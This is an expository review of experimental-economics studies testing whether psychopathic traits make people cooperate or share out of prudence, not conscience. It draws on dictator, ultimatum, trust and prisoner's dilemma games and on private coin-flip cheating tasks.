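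On the bookkeeper's calculation, the measured effect of the threat of punishment should depend on who is surveyed. If a bookkeeper has 25,000 to lose and the perceived chance of detection rises from 2% to 6%, the expected loss rises from 500 to 1,500. A bookkeeper without guilt would steal 1,000 before the change but not after it. One whose guilt outweighs any gain up to 1,200 wouldn't steal it in either case. In a population made up mostly of the second type, perceived risk would be only weakly related to offending on average, even if it entirely determined whether the first type stole.

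In the traffic-light experiments of Gächter and colleagues, more than half of the participants waited at the red light without any threat of punishment, so a threat could change only the behaviour of the rest.

In surveys, unlike experiments, a low estimate of risk may be a result of offending rather than its cause, because people who break the law and get away with it tend to conclude that the risk is low. Researchers therefore need to ask about risk first and about offences months or years later. People's estimates also bear little relation to how likely or severe punishment actually is where they live, so a government could double the chance of arrest without deterring anyone if people didn't notice the change.

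To find out whether fear of punishment restrains psychopathic people in particular, researchers would have to survey people and test whether the link between perceived risk and offending varies with the strength of their psychopathic traits. Lack of guilt should strengthen the link, because people who feel little guilt have fewer other reasons to obey, while impulsiveness and a weak response to threats should weaken it. If researchers used only a total psychopathy score, they could therefore find no difference even if both effects were large. To detect them, they would need separate scores for callousness and poor self-control.

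## Comparing behaviour in one-shot games with and without a possible reply

Most people who obey a law have both some conscience and some fear of consequences, and surveys can't easily separate the two. Researchers can separate them better by giving the same person the same choice about sharing twice, once with a partner who can do nothing in response and once with a partner who can retaliate. Someone who shares out of sympathy or principle should share about equally both times, while someone who shares only out of prudence should do so only when the partner can retaliate.

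### The dictator game and the ultimatum game

In the dictator game, one player divides a sum of money, say $10, and the other has to accept the split. In the ultimatum game, the other player can reject the offer, and then neither gets anything. Both games are normally anonymous and one-shot, so rejecting an ultimatum offer is the only possible reply.

A selfish dictator keeps the whole $10. In the ultimatum game, a selfish player has to guess how little the partner will accept. A partner who cared only about money would accept $1, which is better than nothing, but many people angrily turn down low offers. Koenigs, Kruepke and Newman (2010), in *Economic decision-making in psychopathy*, gave 47 prisoners in Wisconsin 19 offers each. From the prisoners' answers one can work out what each offer would have earned the person making it, on average:

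| Offer | Share of prisoners' answers accepting it | Amount kept if accepted | Average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 98% | $5 | $4.90 |
| $4 | 92% | $6 | $5.52 |
| $3 | 83% | $7 | $5.81 |
| $2 | 56% | $8 | $4.48 |
| $1 | 52% | $9 | $4.68 |

A prudent, selfish player who knew these acceptance rates would offer $3 in the ultimatum game and nothing in the dictator game, a gap of 30% of the money. A player who thought an equal split was right would offer $5 in both, leaving no gap. There would also be no gap for a callous player who ignored the threat of rejection and offered nothing in either game. The gap therefore indicates prudence only if the ultimatum offer is reasonably high.

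### Where the claim about psychopathic offenders comes from

*Fairness norm violations in anti-social psychopathic offenders in a repeated trust game* (Rosenberger, Pfabigan and colleagues, 2019) summarises earlier work on one-shot games before reporting a new 20-round experiment. According to this summary, psychopathic offenders keep most of the money in the dictator game, where the partner cannot respond, but offer as fair a split as anyone else in the ultimatum game, where the partner can reject the offer. We would expect this difference if they made fair offers out of prudence. But the summary cites only three experiments, and only the one by Koenigs and colleagues compared psychopathic prisoners with other prisoners in both games.

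Twelve of the Wisconsin prisoners scored at least 30 on the PCL-R. Koenigs and colleagues divided them into six with low anxiety and six with high anxiety, on the theory that psychopathy has different causes in the two groups. They compared both groups with 22 prisoners who scored 20 or less. After responding to the 19 offers, each man made one offer in each game, supposedly to an inmate in another state. He wrote each offer on a sheet of paper, which he folded so that the experimenter couldn't see it. Each man received between $10 and $21 to spend at the prison canteen, depending on a random selection of his choices.

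The six low-anxiety psychopathic men offered an average of 52% of the money in the ultimatum game and 25% as dictators. The groups' ultimatum offers hardly differed, but only one of the six split the money evenly as a dictator, compared with 16 of the 22 non-psychopathic prisoners. The six psychopathic men with high anxiety behaved much like the non-psychopathic prisoners in both games.

An offer of 52%, or $5.20, is much more than the $3 that would have earned the most. One possible reason is that these men expected others to be as quick to reject low offers as they were. They accepted only 63% of the $3 offers they received. If everyone had accepted at that rate, offering $3 would have earned $4.41 on average, less than the nearly certain $5 from an even split.

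Their touchiness was imprudent, because turning down $2 from a stranger who will never make another offer costs $2 and gains only revenge. All six psychopathic men rejected at least one unfair offer, whereas 12 of the 22 non-psychopathic men accepted every offer. So the psychopathic men looked the most calculating when making offers but the least calculating when responding to them. Other researchers haven't always found this. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Decision-Making in Offender Populations* describes an experiment by Radke and colleagues in which 18 psychopathic offenders responded to offers much as non-offenders did.

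Koenigs and colleagues also compared the prisoners with patients who had damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a brain region involved in emotion and decisions. Such patients are known for irresponsibility and poor judgement, yet they offered 40% in the ultimatum game and only 9% in the dictator game. Evidently, people can show a large gap between the two games without being very prudent in the rest of life. They may only need to notice that their partner in the ultimatum game can reject the offer.

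The other two experiments that Rosenberger and colleagues cite are larger but less informative about psychopathy. *Behavioral and electrophysiological responses to fairness norm violations in antisocial offenders* (Mayer, Rauss and colleagues, 2018) compared 25 antisocial violent offenders with 24 healthy controls. The offenders offered less than the controls in the dictator game but not in the ultimatum game. But the researchers didn't select the offenders for psychopathy, and most prisoners with antisocial personality disorder are not psychopathic.

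*Investigating social-contextual determinants of cooperation in incarcerated violent offenders* (Scheeff, Jusyte and Schönenberg, 2018) reports a different game, played by 52 violent offenders and 46 controls. Both players had 10 units, and each unit doubled in value when given to the other player. The partner always gave first, usually about half. Participants met 20 partners once and then another 20 twice. At the second meeting, the partner gave as much as the participant had given at the first. A selfish participant who expected this would have given nothing at a single or final meeting, but all 10 units at the first of two, because each unit given would bring back one worth twice as much.

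Across both groups, participants gave 4.0 units at single meetings, 5.4 at the first of two and 3.6 at the last. The offenders gave less than the controls overall (4.3 against 5.1), but there was no sign that the prospect of a reply affected them more. Among the offenders, giving at single meetings correlated at −0.30 with a questionnaire scale for criminal tendencies and only −0.06 with the scale for callousness. Neither correlation was significant after correction for the number of tests. If callous offenders share mainly out of prudence, callousness should have reduced giving most at single meetings.

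The claim about psychopathic offenders therefore depends mostly on six men.

### Relating the gap to psychopathic traits

A better test is whether the gap between each person's two offers increases with their psychopathic traits. Kuper-Smith, Voulgaris and colleagues (2024), in *Social preferences and psychopathy in a sample of male prisoners*, tested this with 35 men in a German prison that provides therapy for sexual and violent offenders. The men divided an imaginary €100 in each game, and 60 per cent offered the same amount both times. The gap correlated at −0.06 with the PCL-R total and 0.00 with Factor 1, the interpersonal and emotional traits.

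There was no sign of the larger gap in more psychopathic men that the Wisconsin results would suggest, but the sample was too small to reliably detect a correlation weaker than about 0.4, and only one man scored 30 or more. The men were also unusually generous, perhaps because the therapy encouraged it or because the experimenter was sitting at the table with them.

The evidence for prudence is better among students. Osumi and Ohira (2017), in *Selective Fair Behavior as a Function of Psychopathic Traits*, asked 348 Japanese undergraduates to divide an imaginary 1,000 yen in the dictator and ultimatum games. They offered a stranger about 370 yen in the dictator game and 490 in the ultimatum game. Students who scored high on primary psychopathy, the callous part of Levenson's scale, raised their offers by about 158 yen when the stranger could reject them, compared with about 87 yen for low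 scorers.

The high scorers still offered slightly less than others when the offer could be rejected. Each extra point on the scale went with 9 yen less in the dictator game and 3 yen less in the ultimatum game, so the possibility of rejection removed about two thirds of the difference. Secondary psychopathy, the impulsive part of Levenson's scale, had no clear effect on the gap.

The students also made offers to an imaginary friend. As dictators, high scorers offered a friend about 129 yen more than a stranger, and low scorers about 46 yen more. A friend can't reject a dictator's offer but can resent it later, so the larger offers to friends could be prudence too. They could also come from affection, and the games can't distinguish affection from the hope of keeping a useful friend. Osumi and Ohira cite a related experiment by Gervais and colleagues, in which people with high primary scores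 were more likely to defect in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, but only if nothing suggested that they would deal with the partner again.

Other student studies support parts of this picture. In *Bargaining with the devil*, Berg, Lilienfeld and Waldman (2013) asked 210 American students to divide an imaginary $10 as dictators. The amount they kept correlated at 0.31 with Levenson's primary scale and 0.35 with Machiavellianism. These students didn't make ultimatum offers, so we don't know whether the callous ones would have offered more if the recipient could reject the offer. In *Exaggerated Intergroup Bias in Economical Decision Making Games*, Gillespie, Mitchell and colleagues (2013) used both the dictator and ultimatum games. As Osumi and Ohira report, primary psychopathy had no effect on offers in either game, though the study had only 60 participants, 50 of them women.

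*The Neural Signature of Social Norm Compliance* (Spitzer et al., 2007) compared how much money participants transferred with and without the threat of punishment while their brains were scanned. Those who raised their transfers most under threat had the most activity in the lateral orbitofrontal cortex, a region involved in evaluating punishment. Activity there was also stronger in people with high Machiavellianism scores. This links Machiavellianism to a strong response to threats only indirectly, because each was associated with activity in the same region.

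### Ordinary people have a gap too

Most people give less when the recipient cannot reply. Kuper-Smith and colleagues cite a meta-analysis, a study that pools earlier results, in which the average offer was 25% in the dictator game and 42% in the ultimatum game. The table compares these averages with the main groups above.

| Group | Dictator offer | Ultimatum offer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average in the meta-analysis | 25% | 42% | 17 points |
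| Six low-anxiety psychopathic prisoners (Koenigs and colleagues) | 25% | 52% | 27 points |
| Patients with prefrontal damage (Koenigs and colleagues) | 9% | 40% | 31 points |
| Students dividing with a stranger (Osumi and Ohira) | 37% | 49% | 12 points |
| German prisoners (Kuper-Smith and colleagues) | 41% | 50% | 9 points |

In the dictator game, the six psychopathic prisoners gave exactly as much as the average participant does. They look selfish only compared with the other prisoners, most of whom split the money evenly. The gap between their offers with and without a possible reply is larger than average because they offered more than average when the recipient could retaliate.

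So neither a low dictator offer nor a gap between dictator and ultimatum offers shows that someone lacks a conscience. It is more useful to compare the gaps of people with stronger and weaker traits who played under the same conditions, but this comparison is also limited. Nearly everyone in Osumi and Ohira's study offered about half in the ultimatum game, so people who were already generous as dictators had little room to increase their offers. The larger gap among callous students therefore mostly reflects their smaller offers when the recipient couldn't reject them. Their ultimatum offers add evidence that they noticed the threat of rejection and responded to it.

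### One-shot dilemmas and trust games

Many other one-shot experiments have no version in which the partner can reply. They measure how selfishly people act when it is safe to do so, but not whether a threat would change their behaviour.

*The psychopath's dilemma* (Curry, Chesters and Viding, 2011) found that people who scored high on some parts of the Psychopathic Personality Inventory cooperated less in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas. The link was strongest for Machiavellian Egocentricity, a scale for ruthless self-interest. In the usual version of the game, a player might defect only because they expect the partner to. According to *Take the Money and Run* (Ibáñez, Sabater-Grande and colleagues, 2016), the study also used a version in which one player moves first, and high scorers were less likely to return cooperation. Fear of betrayal can't explain that result, because the partner had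 already cooperated.

In the trust game, the first player can either take a safe, equal payment for both players or trust the second player with a larger sum. The second player then either shares that sum equally or keeps most of it, which leaves the first player with less than the safe payment. The game ends there, so the second player is in much the same position as the dictator in a dictator game, except that the first player has just trusted them.

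Ibáñez and colleagues had 220 Spanish students play this game once for real money, half of them in each role. Those who betrayed the first player tended to be more psychopathic, disinhibited and impulsive. Students who did better on a test of abstract reasoning were more likely to share. If betrayal came mainly from clever calculation, one would expect them to share less often.

Balafoutas and colleagues used a similar game with inmates of two prisons in Crete. If the first player didn't trust the second, each got €10. If he did, the second player chose between €20 each and €35 for himself with €5 for his partner. About two thirds of second players shared equally. They averaged 33 on Levenson's primary scale, which runs from 16 to 64, while those who took the €35 averaged 41. The two groups scored about the same on the secondary scale, so the men who took more were mainly colder rather than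 more impulsive. In a prisoner's dilemma, 55% of the inmates cooperated, and the defectors scored higher on both scales.

The inmates also played a corruption game, in which a "public official" chose between two firms offering different combinations of quality and bribes. Officials who took the larger bribe had much higher psychopathy scores than those who chose quality. But there were only 23 officials, and the honest ones averaged 15.7 on the primary scale, below its lowest possible score of 16, so something was probably wrong with the scoring.

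In the most recent trust experiment, Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2025, *How psychopathic traits affect individuals' trust decisions and outcome evaluations*; reported in Petrova, 2026, *Brain wave monitoring reveals how psychopathic traits disrupt trust and reward*) selected 44 students with high or low psychopathy scores from a pool of more than 300. Each student played 150 rounds as the first player, and a computer program decided whether the supposed partners shared. High scorers trusted in 53% of rounds and low scorers in 62%. A first player who keeps the money isn't betraying anyone, so the experiment measures willingness to take a risk on a stranger. It doesn't test whether people treat others worse when those others can't retaliate.

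### How the comparison can mislead

Participants may not believe that the partner exists, and sometimes they are right. Koenigs and colleagues made up the offers that supposedly came from other inmates, and the partners in Scheeff's experiment were photographs. Someone who realises this can keep all the money without taking it from anyone. If manipulative people are quicker to suspect a trick, they will seem more selfish than they are.

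Other participants may believe that the experimenters are watching them more closely than the experimenters admit. Balafoutas's inmates seemed to doubt that the experimenters were independent of the prison, and Kuper-Smith and colleagues suspect that some of their men worried about parole. For a prisoner with such doubts, the dictator game has possible consequences, because the prison could respond even if his partner can't. A careful, callous man would then have good reason to split the money evenly, and could look as decent as everyone else in a test meant to identify people like him.

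The stakes are also low. Participants in Scheeff's experiment earned about €2 from the game, and several of the other experiments used imaginary money. Someone who shares €10 might still steal €10,000, or might not bother to be selfish over €2. Giving the same person both games also makes the purpose of the experiment easy to guess. Osumi and Ohira acknowledge that their students may have felt they ought to respond to the threat.

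With samples this small, one person can change the result. If one of the six men in Wisconsin had offered $5 more as a dictator, the group's average would have risen from 25% to 33%. Kuper-Smith and colleagues calculated that 90 participants would be needed to reliably detect a correlation of 0.26. An experiment of that size, with real money, both games and a wide range of PCL-R scores, could show whether the gap grows with Factor 1.

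## Reading behaviour in repeated games

Most real dealings are repeated, unlike a one-shot game. If prudence is what restrains callous but careful people, they should cooperate while many rounds remain and their partner punishes cheating, and cheat when their partner tolerates it or the game is about to end.

*Exaggerated Intergroup Bias in Economical Decision Making Games* describes Mealey's theory that people with primary psychopathy (the callous kind) cheat as a fixed strategy. This brings quick gains but loses in the long run, because others stop dealing with a known cheat. Mealey expected people with secondary psychopathy (the impulsive kind) to be more flexible.

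The best test would have the same people play both short and long games, as Scheeff's experiment did on a small scale by having violent offenders meet partners once or twice. Most researchers have used one long game and compared people with stronger and weaker psychopathic traits. In a single long game, a high rate of defection is weak evidence about prudence, and it matters more whether people defected when doing so benefited them.

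### Forgiving opponents

In 2008 Mokros and colleagues published an experiment with 24 psychopathic patients from two German secure hospitals and 24 men from the general population. *A Comparison of Professional Traders and Psychopaths* (Noll, Endrass and colleagues, 2012) gives its details and raw figures. Each man imagined a water shortage lasting 40 days. Every day he could collect his own ration or take his neighbour's as well. If both took only their own, they got 5 litres each. If both stole, they got 1 each, and if only one stole, he got 8 and the other got nothing. The neighbour was a computer program that cooperated until the player had stolen twice in a row, and resumed cooperating as soon as he stopped.

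With such a neighbour, a selfish player would do better by stealing on some days than by being completely honest. Complete honesty brought 200 litres. Stealing every day would have brought only 54, but stealing every other day, and on both of the last two days, would have brought 263. A calculating player might have noticed after a few rounds that a single theft had no consequences.

Fourteen of the 24 patients never stole. The group averages imply that the other ten stole about ten times each and finished with about 212 litres. They gained 12 litres by stealing, while their neighbour lost about 45. Only two of the comparison men stole. The patients were therefore more selfish than ordinary men, but they gained little by it. Rosenberger and colleagues describe the experiment as one in which psychopathic offenders tricked their partners into expecting cooperation and then betrayed them. The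 raw figures hardly support this description, since more than half the patients never stole.

Noll and colleagues gave the same game to 28 bank traders, and 22 of them stole. The traders averaged 12 thefts, nearly three times as many as the patients, and ended up with 202 litres. They had heard the patients' results beforehand and played for no reward, so some may have treated the game as a contest. Still, a high rate of defection doesn't require psychopathy.

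In *Neural Correlates of Social Cooperation and Non-Cooperation as a Function of Psychopathy*, Rilling, Glenn and colleagues (2007) scanned the brains of 30 people from an American university while they played two 20-round games. The players had met their supposed partners, but a program made the partners' choices. It cooperated in the first round and whenever the player had just cooperated, and it defected two times in three after the player defected. Across all 30 players, psychopathy scores did not correlate significantly with how often they cooperated. Among the 15 men, however, those with higher total scores on the Levenson psychopathy scale tended to cooperate less (r = −0.58) and were less likely to keep cooperating after a round of mutual cooperation (r = −0.64). The Psychopathic Personality Inventory showed no such correlations in the same men, so the result depends on 15 people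 and on the choice of questionnaire.

High scorers also cooperated more often in rounds when the partner defected, mainly just after they had broken off mutual cooperation themselves. Rilling and colleagues suspect that being punished bothered high scorers too little for them to learn to avoid it. But cooperating at that point was also the quickest way to restore mutual cooperation with this program, so some of them may have been trying to do that.

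In the brain scans, low scorers showed more activity in a frontal region associated with mental effort when they defected, as if they had to override an urge to cooperate. Rilling and colleagues propose that high scorers instead have an urge to defect and need effort to cooperate. That would fit cooperating out of prudence quite well. The evidence is thin, though, because part of it appeared only with partners from the player's own (invented) group. High scorers also reported about as much guilt as others after exploiting a partner.

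A larger experiment by Testori's group found less. In *When do psychopathic traits affect cooperative behaviour?* (2019), 314 people set prices for a shop over 15 rounds against a program as forgiving as the one in the water game. Players with higher disinhibition were less likely to follow one cooperative choice with another, but disinhibition had no clear effect on how much they cooperated overall or how readily they returned to cooperating after defecting. Meanness and boldness had no clear effect on any of these three measures.

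In this game, too, occasional defection earned more than steady cooperation. Two rounds of cooperation earned 6 points, while one defection followed by one cooperation earned 7. The disinhibited players' lapses may therefore not have lowered their scores, but if the lapses came from calculation, one would expect them to be associated with meanness at least as strongly as with poor self-control. The experiment also had the serious weakness that more than half the participants (165) gave the lowest possible rating when asked whether they believed they were playing a real person.

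Testori, Harris and colleagues (2019), in *The effect of psychopathy on cooperative strategies in an iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, ran a similar 30-round game with 192 people and found a very small effect of a different trait, fearless dominance, which is close to boldness. People who scored higher on it cooperated slightly less. Whatever their traits, players who thought their opponent was human sustained cooperation better than those who knew it was a program. Every player received a flat £2, so selfish play earned them no extra money.

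Noll and colleagues also mention an early experiment by Widom (1976), in which psychopathic men cooperated as much as controls. So the link between psychopathy and defection against a forgiving or unknown opponent is clear in some studies and absent in others, and it rarely involves the same trait twice. Even a consistent link would not settle the main question, because a forgiving opponent gives a selfish player little reason to cooperate.

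### Harsh opponents

Baggio's thesis, *The Influence of Opponent Strategy and Psychopathic Traits*, varied the threat of retaliation by having 177 students play long games against programs that ranged from very harsh to very lenient. Overall, students cooperated more with lenient opponents and earned more from them. Baggio found no greater effect of harshness on callous students' cooperation or earnings than on other students'. A greater effect would be expected if callous students cooperated out of fear of retaliation. Students high in fearless dominance tended to score more points in the second half of each game.

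Balbuena and colleagues report a different result from the version that Baggio and Benning published in 2022, in which fearless dominance was an advantage against forgiving opponents and a disadvantage against harsh ones. Balbuena and colleagues infer that psychopathic people adjust their selfishness to the opponent, but the published result seems to point the other way. Someone who adjusted well would have no reason to do worse than other people against a harsh opponent. The losses look more like those of a player whom punishment didn't deter.

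### Violent offenders in a trust game

Rosenberger and colleagues tested 25 violent offenders from a Viennese prison for mentally disordered offenders and 23 men with no record of offending, matched for age, education and intelligence. The offenders' PCL-R scores ranged from 8 to 32 and averaged 20.

Each man played 20 rounds with the same investor. In every round the investor had 20 units of money and sent some to the participant. The experimenter tripled this amount, and the participant returned as much as he liked. The participant thought the investor was the man sitting behind a screen, but the researchers had programmed the investments to resemble tit-for-tat. A stingy return could therefore lead to smaller investments later.

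The researchers called a return fair if both players finished the round with the same amount. If the investor sends x units, he has 20 − x left and the participant has 3x, so the fair return is 2x − 10. For an investment of 12, it is 14, which leaves both men with 22.

The offenders made fair returns in 12.6% of trials and the other men in 21.96%. Offenders with higher scores on Factor 2, the impulsive and antisocial part of the PCL-R, made fewer fair returns. The higher-scoring half made them in 7.5% of trials and the lower-scoring half in about 19%. Factor 1, the interpersonal and emotional part, showed no clear link to fair returns, though the researchers had expected it to matter most.

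A cool calculator would look different. Coldness would be associated with unfair returns, because a man who cares nothing for his partner has no reason to split the money equally unless doing so earns him more. Nearly all his unfair returns would favour himself, and he would make more money than other people, at least over 20 rounds.

None of this happened. The offenders' most common choice was to return more than the fair amount, so that the investor came out ahead. Men with higher Factor 2 scores made more unfair returns of both kinds, too high and too low, relative to fair ones. When they favoured themselves, they returned especially little, the only result that clearly suggests greed. The offenders earned an average of 357 units and the other men 348, a difference well within chance. Earnings had no clear link with either factor. If the investor had sent everything in every round and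 the participant had always split the total equally, each would have earned 600.

Rosenberger and colleagues suggest that the generous returns might have been meant to manipulate the investor. This is possible, since a generous return can encourage a large investment. But manipulation that brings in no extra money is hard to tell apart from erratic play, which one would expect from impulsive men. The definition of fairness makes erratic play a more likely explanation, because a man who returned 13 or 15 units instead of 14 was as "unfair" as one who kept everything. Some of the difference between the groups could therefore come from careless arithmetic.

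The result counts against the idea that violent offenders with psychopathic traits are typically shrewd about their own interests. It is weaker evidence about cold people with good self-control. The experiment was too small to rule out a substantial effect of Factor 1, or to show that the two factors differ in their effects. The researchers excluded two non-offenders because they had returned nothing, which probably removed the most selfish men from the comparison group. The stakes were also low, at about €7 per person.

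### Students playing one another for money

In most of these experiments the partner was a program, but Balbuena and colleagues had pairs of male students play each other. The students sat back to back and played 40 rounds with the payoffs from the earlier example (2.5 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 for a lone defector and 0 for his partner). Thirty-one students had high Levenson scores and 29 had low ones. They formed nine pairs of high scorers, eight pairs of low scorers and 13 mixed pairs.

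The researchers expected high scorers to defect more. High scorers' odds of defecting were 1.35 times those of low scorers, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.74 to 2.47, so the true difference could be nil or fairly large. The partner's previous move mattered more. When one player defected, the odds that the other would defect in the next round were 2.34 times as high. Defection also became more common as the game went on.

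The groups differed mainly after a partner defected, when high scorers defected 78% of the time and low scorers 68%. After a partner cooperated, or in the first round, the figures were 42% and 45%. The statistical test treated every choice as independent, although each player made 40, so the evidence for the ten-point difference is weaker than it appears.

They conclude that harsh punishment by high scorers deters defection and may promote cooperation. Their figures allow a rough check, assuming each player responds only to the partner's last move. Against a high scorer, someone who always defects would average about 1.9 points a round, and someone who always cooperates about 1.45. Against a low scorer, the averages would be 2.3 and 1.4. So high scorers' punishment made defection less profitable, but defecting still earned more points than cooperating.

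Total earnings were almost the same, at 73.5 points for high scorers and 74 for low scorers. A difference appeared only in a statistical model that accounted for the players' choices and the type of pair. High scorers then earned about half a point more per round than low scorers, but lost about one point per round when they played each other. The researchers take this as a sign that psychopathic traits are most advantageous when they are rare. But in the same model, a pair of high scorers earned only about 0.2 points less per round than a pair of low scorers. The mixed pairs stood out more because their odds of defecting were about half those of the other pairs, and nobody has a good explanation for this.

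The students played for small amounts of real money. Each point was worth one cent, so 40 rounds of mutual cooperation would have earned each student a dollar, and 40 rounds of mutual defection 40 cents.

### What the computer simulation adds

Balbuena and colleagues then put the students' defection rates into a simulation of evolution. Each virtual player defected with the probabilities measured in either high or low scorers. Types that earned more than average became more common in the next generation.

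The population started with 90% low scorers, 5% high scorers and 5% tit-for-tat players. Tit-for-tat took over in all 50 runs. Two tit-for-tat players earned 100 points each over 40 rounds because neither started a fight, while two high scorers earned 75 each and two low scorers earned 80 each.

The researchers also tried a sloppier kind of tit-for-tat, which defected without provocation 15% of the time and let 15% of defections go unpunished. This time the high scorers took over in all 50 runs, but they earned only one point more than low scorers did, 81 to 80 against a low scorer and 75 to 74 against a high scorer. A one-point advantage can decide the outcome over tens of thousands of generations, but this one depends on defection rates estimated from 60 students. The virtual players also couldn't learn or look ahead, so the simulation can't show whether a callous person would change strategy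 to protect future gains.

### The effect of the group

Testori, Hoyle and Eisenbarth (2019), in *How group composition affects cooperation in fixed networks*, put 190 students into small groups, with each student between two neighbours on a virtual ring. In each of 50 rounds, a student could spend 10 points per neighbour to give both of them 60 points, or do nothing. On average, high scorers made up none, a fifth or half of the group.

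Groups that were half high scorers cooperated clearly less than groups with none. Estimates from the fitted model are that a typical student cooperated about 49% of the time in the half-high-scorer groups and 70% in the groups with none. Groups that were one-fifth high scorers did not clearly differ from groups with none. Once the researchers accounted for the group, a student's own score no longer predicted cooperation. One possible explanation is that a few defectors drive their neighbours to defect in self-defence, so people who would otherwise cooperate end up behaving like the rest of the group.

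Mixing high and low scorers reduced cooperation here, whereas Balbuena and colleagues found that it increased cooperation in pairs. There are reasons to be cautious about both results. Students in the ring experiment counted as "high" if they scored above 101 on a questionnaire where the average was 98, and so small a difference in personality seems unlikely to change a whole group. The analysis also didn't account for group members influencing one another. There were only eight groups in one condition and nine in the other, so if cooperation collapsed by chance in a couple of groups, that could have produced much of the difference.

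### Partners who aren't worth keeping

People playing a one-shot game may still meet again. Gervais, Kline and colleagues (2013), in *The strategy of psychopathy*, let students who didn't know each other talk for a while and then surprised them with a single prisoner's dilemma. Students high in primary psychopathy defected more against people they seemed unlikely to meet again and against people who had interrupted them often. *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during "Small Talk" with Strangers*, by the same team, explains that common ground, such as a shared acquaintance or the same academic major, was the sign that two students might meet again.

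This is the best evidence among these experiments that callous people take the future into account. They cooperated more with people who might matter to them later, whereas Mealey's fixed cheat would have defected against everyone. But they may have cooperated because common ground made them like the other person, and defected against someone who kept interrupting out of spite. The follow-up analysis found that the students were poor at guessing who would defect, so a short conversation can't replace watching what people do.

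### How to read a record of play

A record of who cooperated and when can distinguish prudence from conscience or impulsiveness, but only if the partner's moves are in it too.

The first move comes before the partner has done anything, so it depends on what the player expects. In a long game, a decent player and a patient selfish one both have reason to start by cooperating. An opening defection may indicate impatience or equally distrust, and many ordinary players open by defecting.

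Retaliating after a defection isn't a sign of callousness, since tit-for-tat does it every time. A more useful measure is how much more often someone defects after their partner has defected than after their partner has cooperated. In Balbuena and colleagues' experiment, this gap was 36 percentage points for high scorers and 23 for low scorers, so the high scorers were, if anything, more responsive to their partners. A player with no gap isn't reacting to incentives, whatever their motives.

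A player's choices don't always reveal his strategy. The program in the water game never defected first, so the 14 patients who never stole had no defection to respond to. They could have been unconditional cooperators or men who would have retaliated forever after a single theft, since both would leave the same record. Testori, Harris and colleagues tried to infer each player's strategy by comparing 30 rounds of choices with well-known strategies. Coldheartedness was positively associated with one forgiving strategy and negatively with another that was nearly the same, which suggests that 30 rounds are too few to distinguish such similar strategies.

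How players behave after cooperation breaks down may reveal more. Suppose two players with Balbuena's payoffs are stuck in mutual defection with 20 rounds left. One of them could cooperate for two rounds to see if the other responds. That player loses 2 points if the attempt fails and gains 27.5 if the partner cooperates from the second round onward. A calculating player should therefore try it even if the chance of success is only about 7%. Someone who never tries is more likely to be angry or distrustful than prudent.

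The last rounds should be the best place to distinguish prudence from conscience, provided that the players know when the game will end and the partner has cooperated until then. The experiments are least helpful on these rounds. Rosenberger and colleagues analysed all 20 rounds together. In both shop games the program defected in the last two rounds, so a player who defected then may only have been retaliating. In the ring experiment, cooperation declined significantly over the second half only in the groups without high scorers, perhaps because it was already low in the others. To identify a prudent player, an experimenter would have to see the same person cooperate steadily with a partner who retaliates, cheat a partner who doesn't, and then betray the first partner in a final round that both players knew was coming.

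## Measuring cheating when detection seems unlikely

In economic games, somebody usually sees the result of a selfish choice, even if only an anonymous partner. The cashier with the broken camera has no such witness. Psychologists and economists recreate this situation with tasks in which people can lie for money and nobody can prove it.

If prudence is what restrains callous people, they should cheat more than others when they feel safe, and the difference should shrink when cheating carries a real risk of punishment. Most cheating experiments test only the first prediction, because they involve no such risk.

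### Private coin flips and die rolls

In the simplest task, each participant flips a coin in private and reports the result. Heads earns a few dollars and tails earns nothing. If 100 people all tell the truth, about 50 will report heads. Suppose 70 do. About 50 people must have flipped tails, and 20 of them lied, so the estimated share of would-be losers who lied is

(0.70 − 0.50)/0.50 = 0.40, or 40%

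Heck, Thielmann and colleagues (2018), in *Who lies?*, give the general rule. Let p be the chance of an honest win and d the share of people who would claim a win whatever happened. The share reporting a win is then d + (1 − d)p, which rearranges to

d = (share reporting a win − p)/(1 − p)

For a die with one winning number, p is 1/6. If 40% of people report that number, d is about 28%. The rule assumes that nobody who wins reports a loss.

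The estimate describes the group, not individuals. Of the 70 people who reported heads, 50 really flipped heads, so each claim has a 29% chance of being a lie. The experimenter can't tell which claims are lies, which makes participants feel safe but also makes the method imprecise. With 100 participants, the 95% confidence interval around the 40% is roughly 22% to 58%, so it takes a very large sample to show that liars differ from other people in personality.

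Asking for more flips makes it a little easier to tell who cheated. In *Dark versus light personality types and moral choice*, Dickinson asked more than 2,400 people online to flip a coin ten times and paid them 15 cents for each head they reported. An honest person gets ten heads about once in a thousand attempts, so two or three people in a sample this size would report ten heads even if everyone were honest. People with higher combined scores on psychopathy, narcissism, Machiavellianism and sadism reported more heads, but each trait on its own was only marginally related to the number reported.

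Dickinson also found people who probably never flipped the coin. In an earlier laboratory experiment, where researchers could watch the flips, only about 1% of people finished in under 43 seconds. Online participants who took less than 45 seconds were more likely to score high on psychopathy and sadism, even if they reported five heads or fewer. People who skipped the flips and reported so few heads gained no extra money and only saved effort, which looks more like laziness than calculated fraud.

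### Recording who cheated

To identify individual cheats, the experimenter has to know the true answer without the participants realising it. *From vulnerability to duplicity* describes a task with eight anagrams, three of them unsolvable, so anyone who claims to have solved one of those three counts as a cheat. In one of the 16 studies that Heck's team pooled, Perugini and Leone secretly filmed the die rolls of 37 people and left out anyone who had really rolled the winning number.

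These designs count cheating directly and need much smaller samples to test a link with personality. But they work only if participants believe they won't be caught. A suspicious person might stay honest out of prudence, which the task is supposed to rule out. Impossible puzzles could also count an honest person's mistake as cheating.

### Ordinary people cheat too

People without dark triad traits also cheat when they can't be caught. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) reports that the share of completely honest people usually lies between 40% and nearly 70%, and a large meta-analysis by Gerlach and colleagues found cheating rates of about 50% across the common tasks. Strong psychopathic traits are far too rare to account for that much cheating.

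However, few people cheat as much as they can. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* cites two experiments in which only 2.5% and 3.5% of participants lied as much as the task allowed. Shalvi, Levine and colleagues (2025) report in *The science of honesty* that a significant fraction of people refuse to tell a single lie even for €150. Their explanation is that people want the money but also want to keep seeing themselves as honest, so they refuse or cheat only a little.

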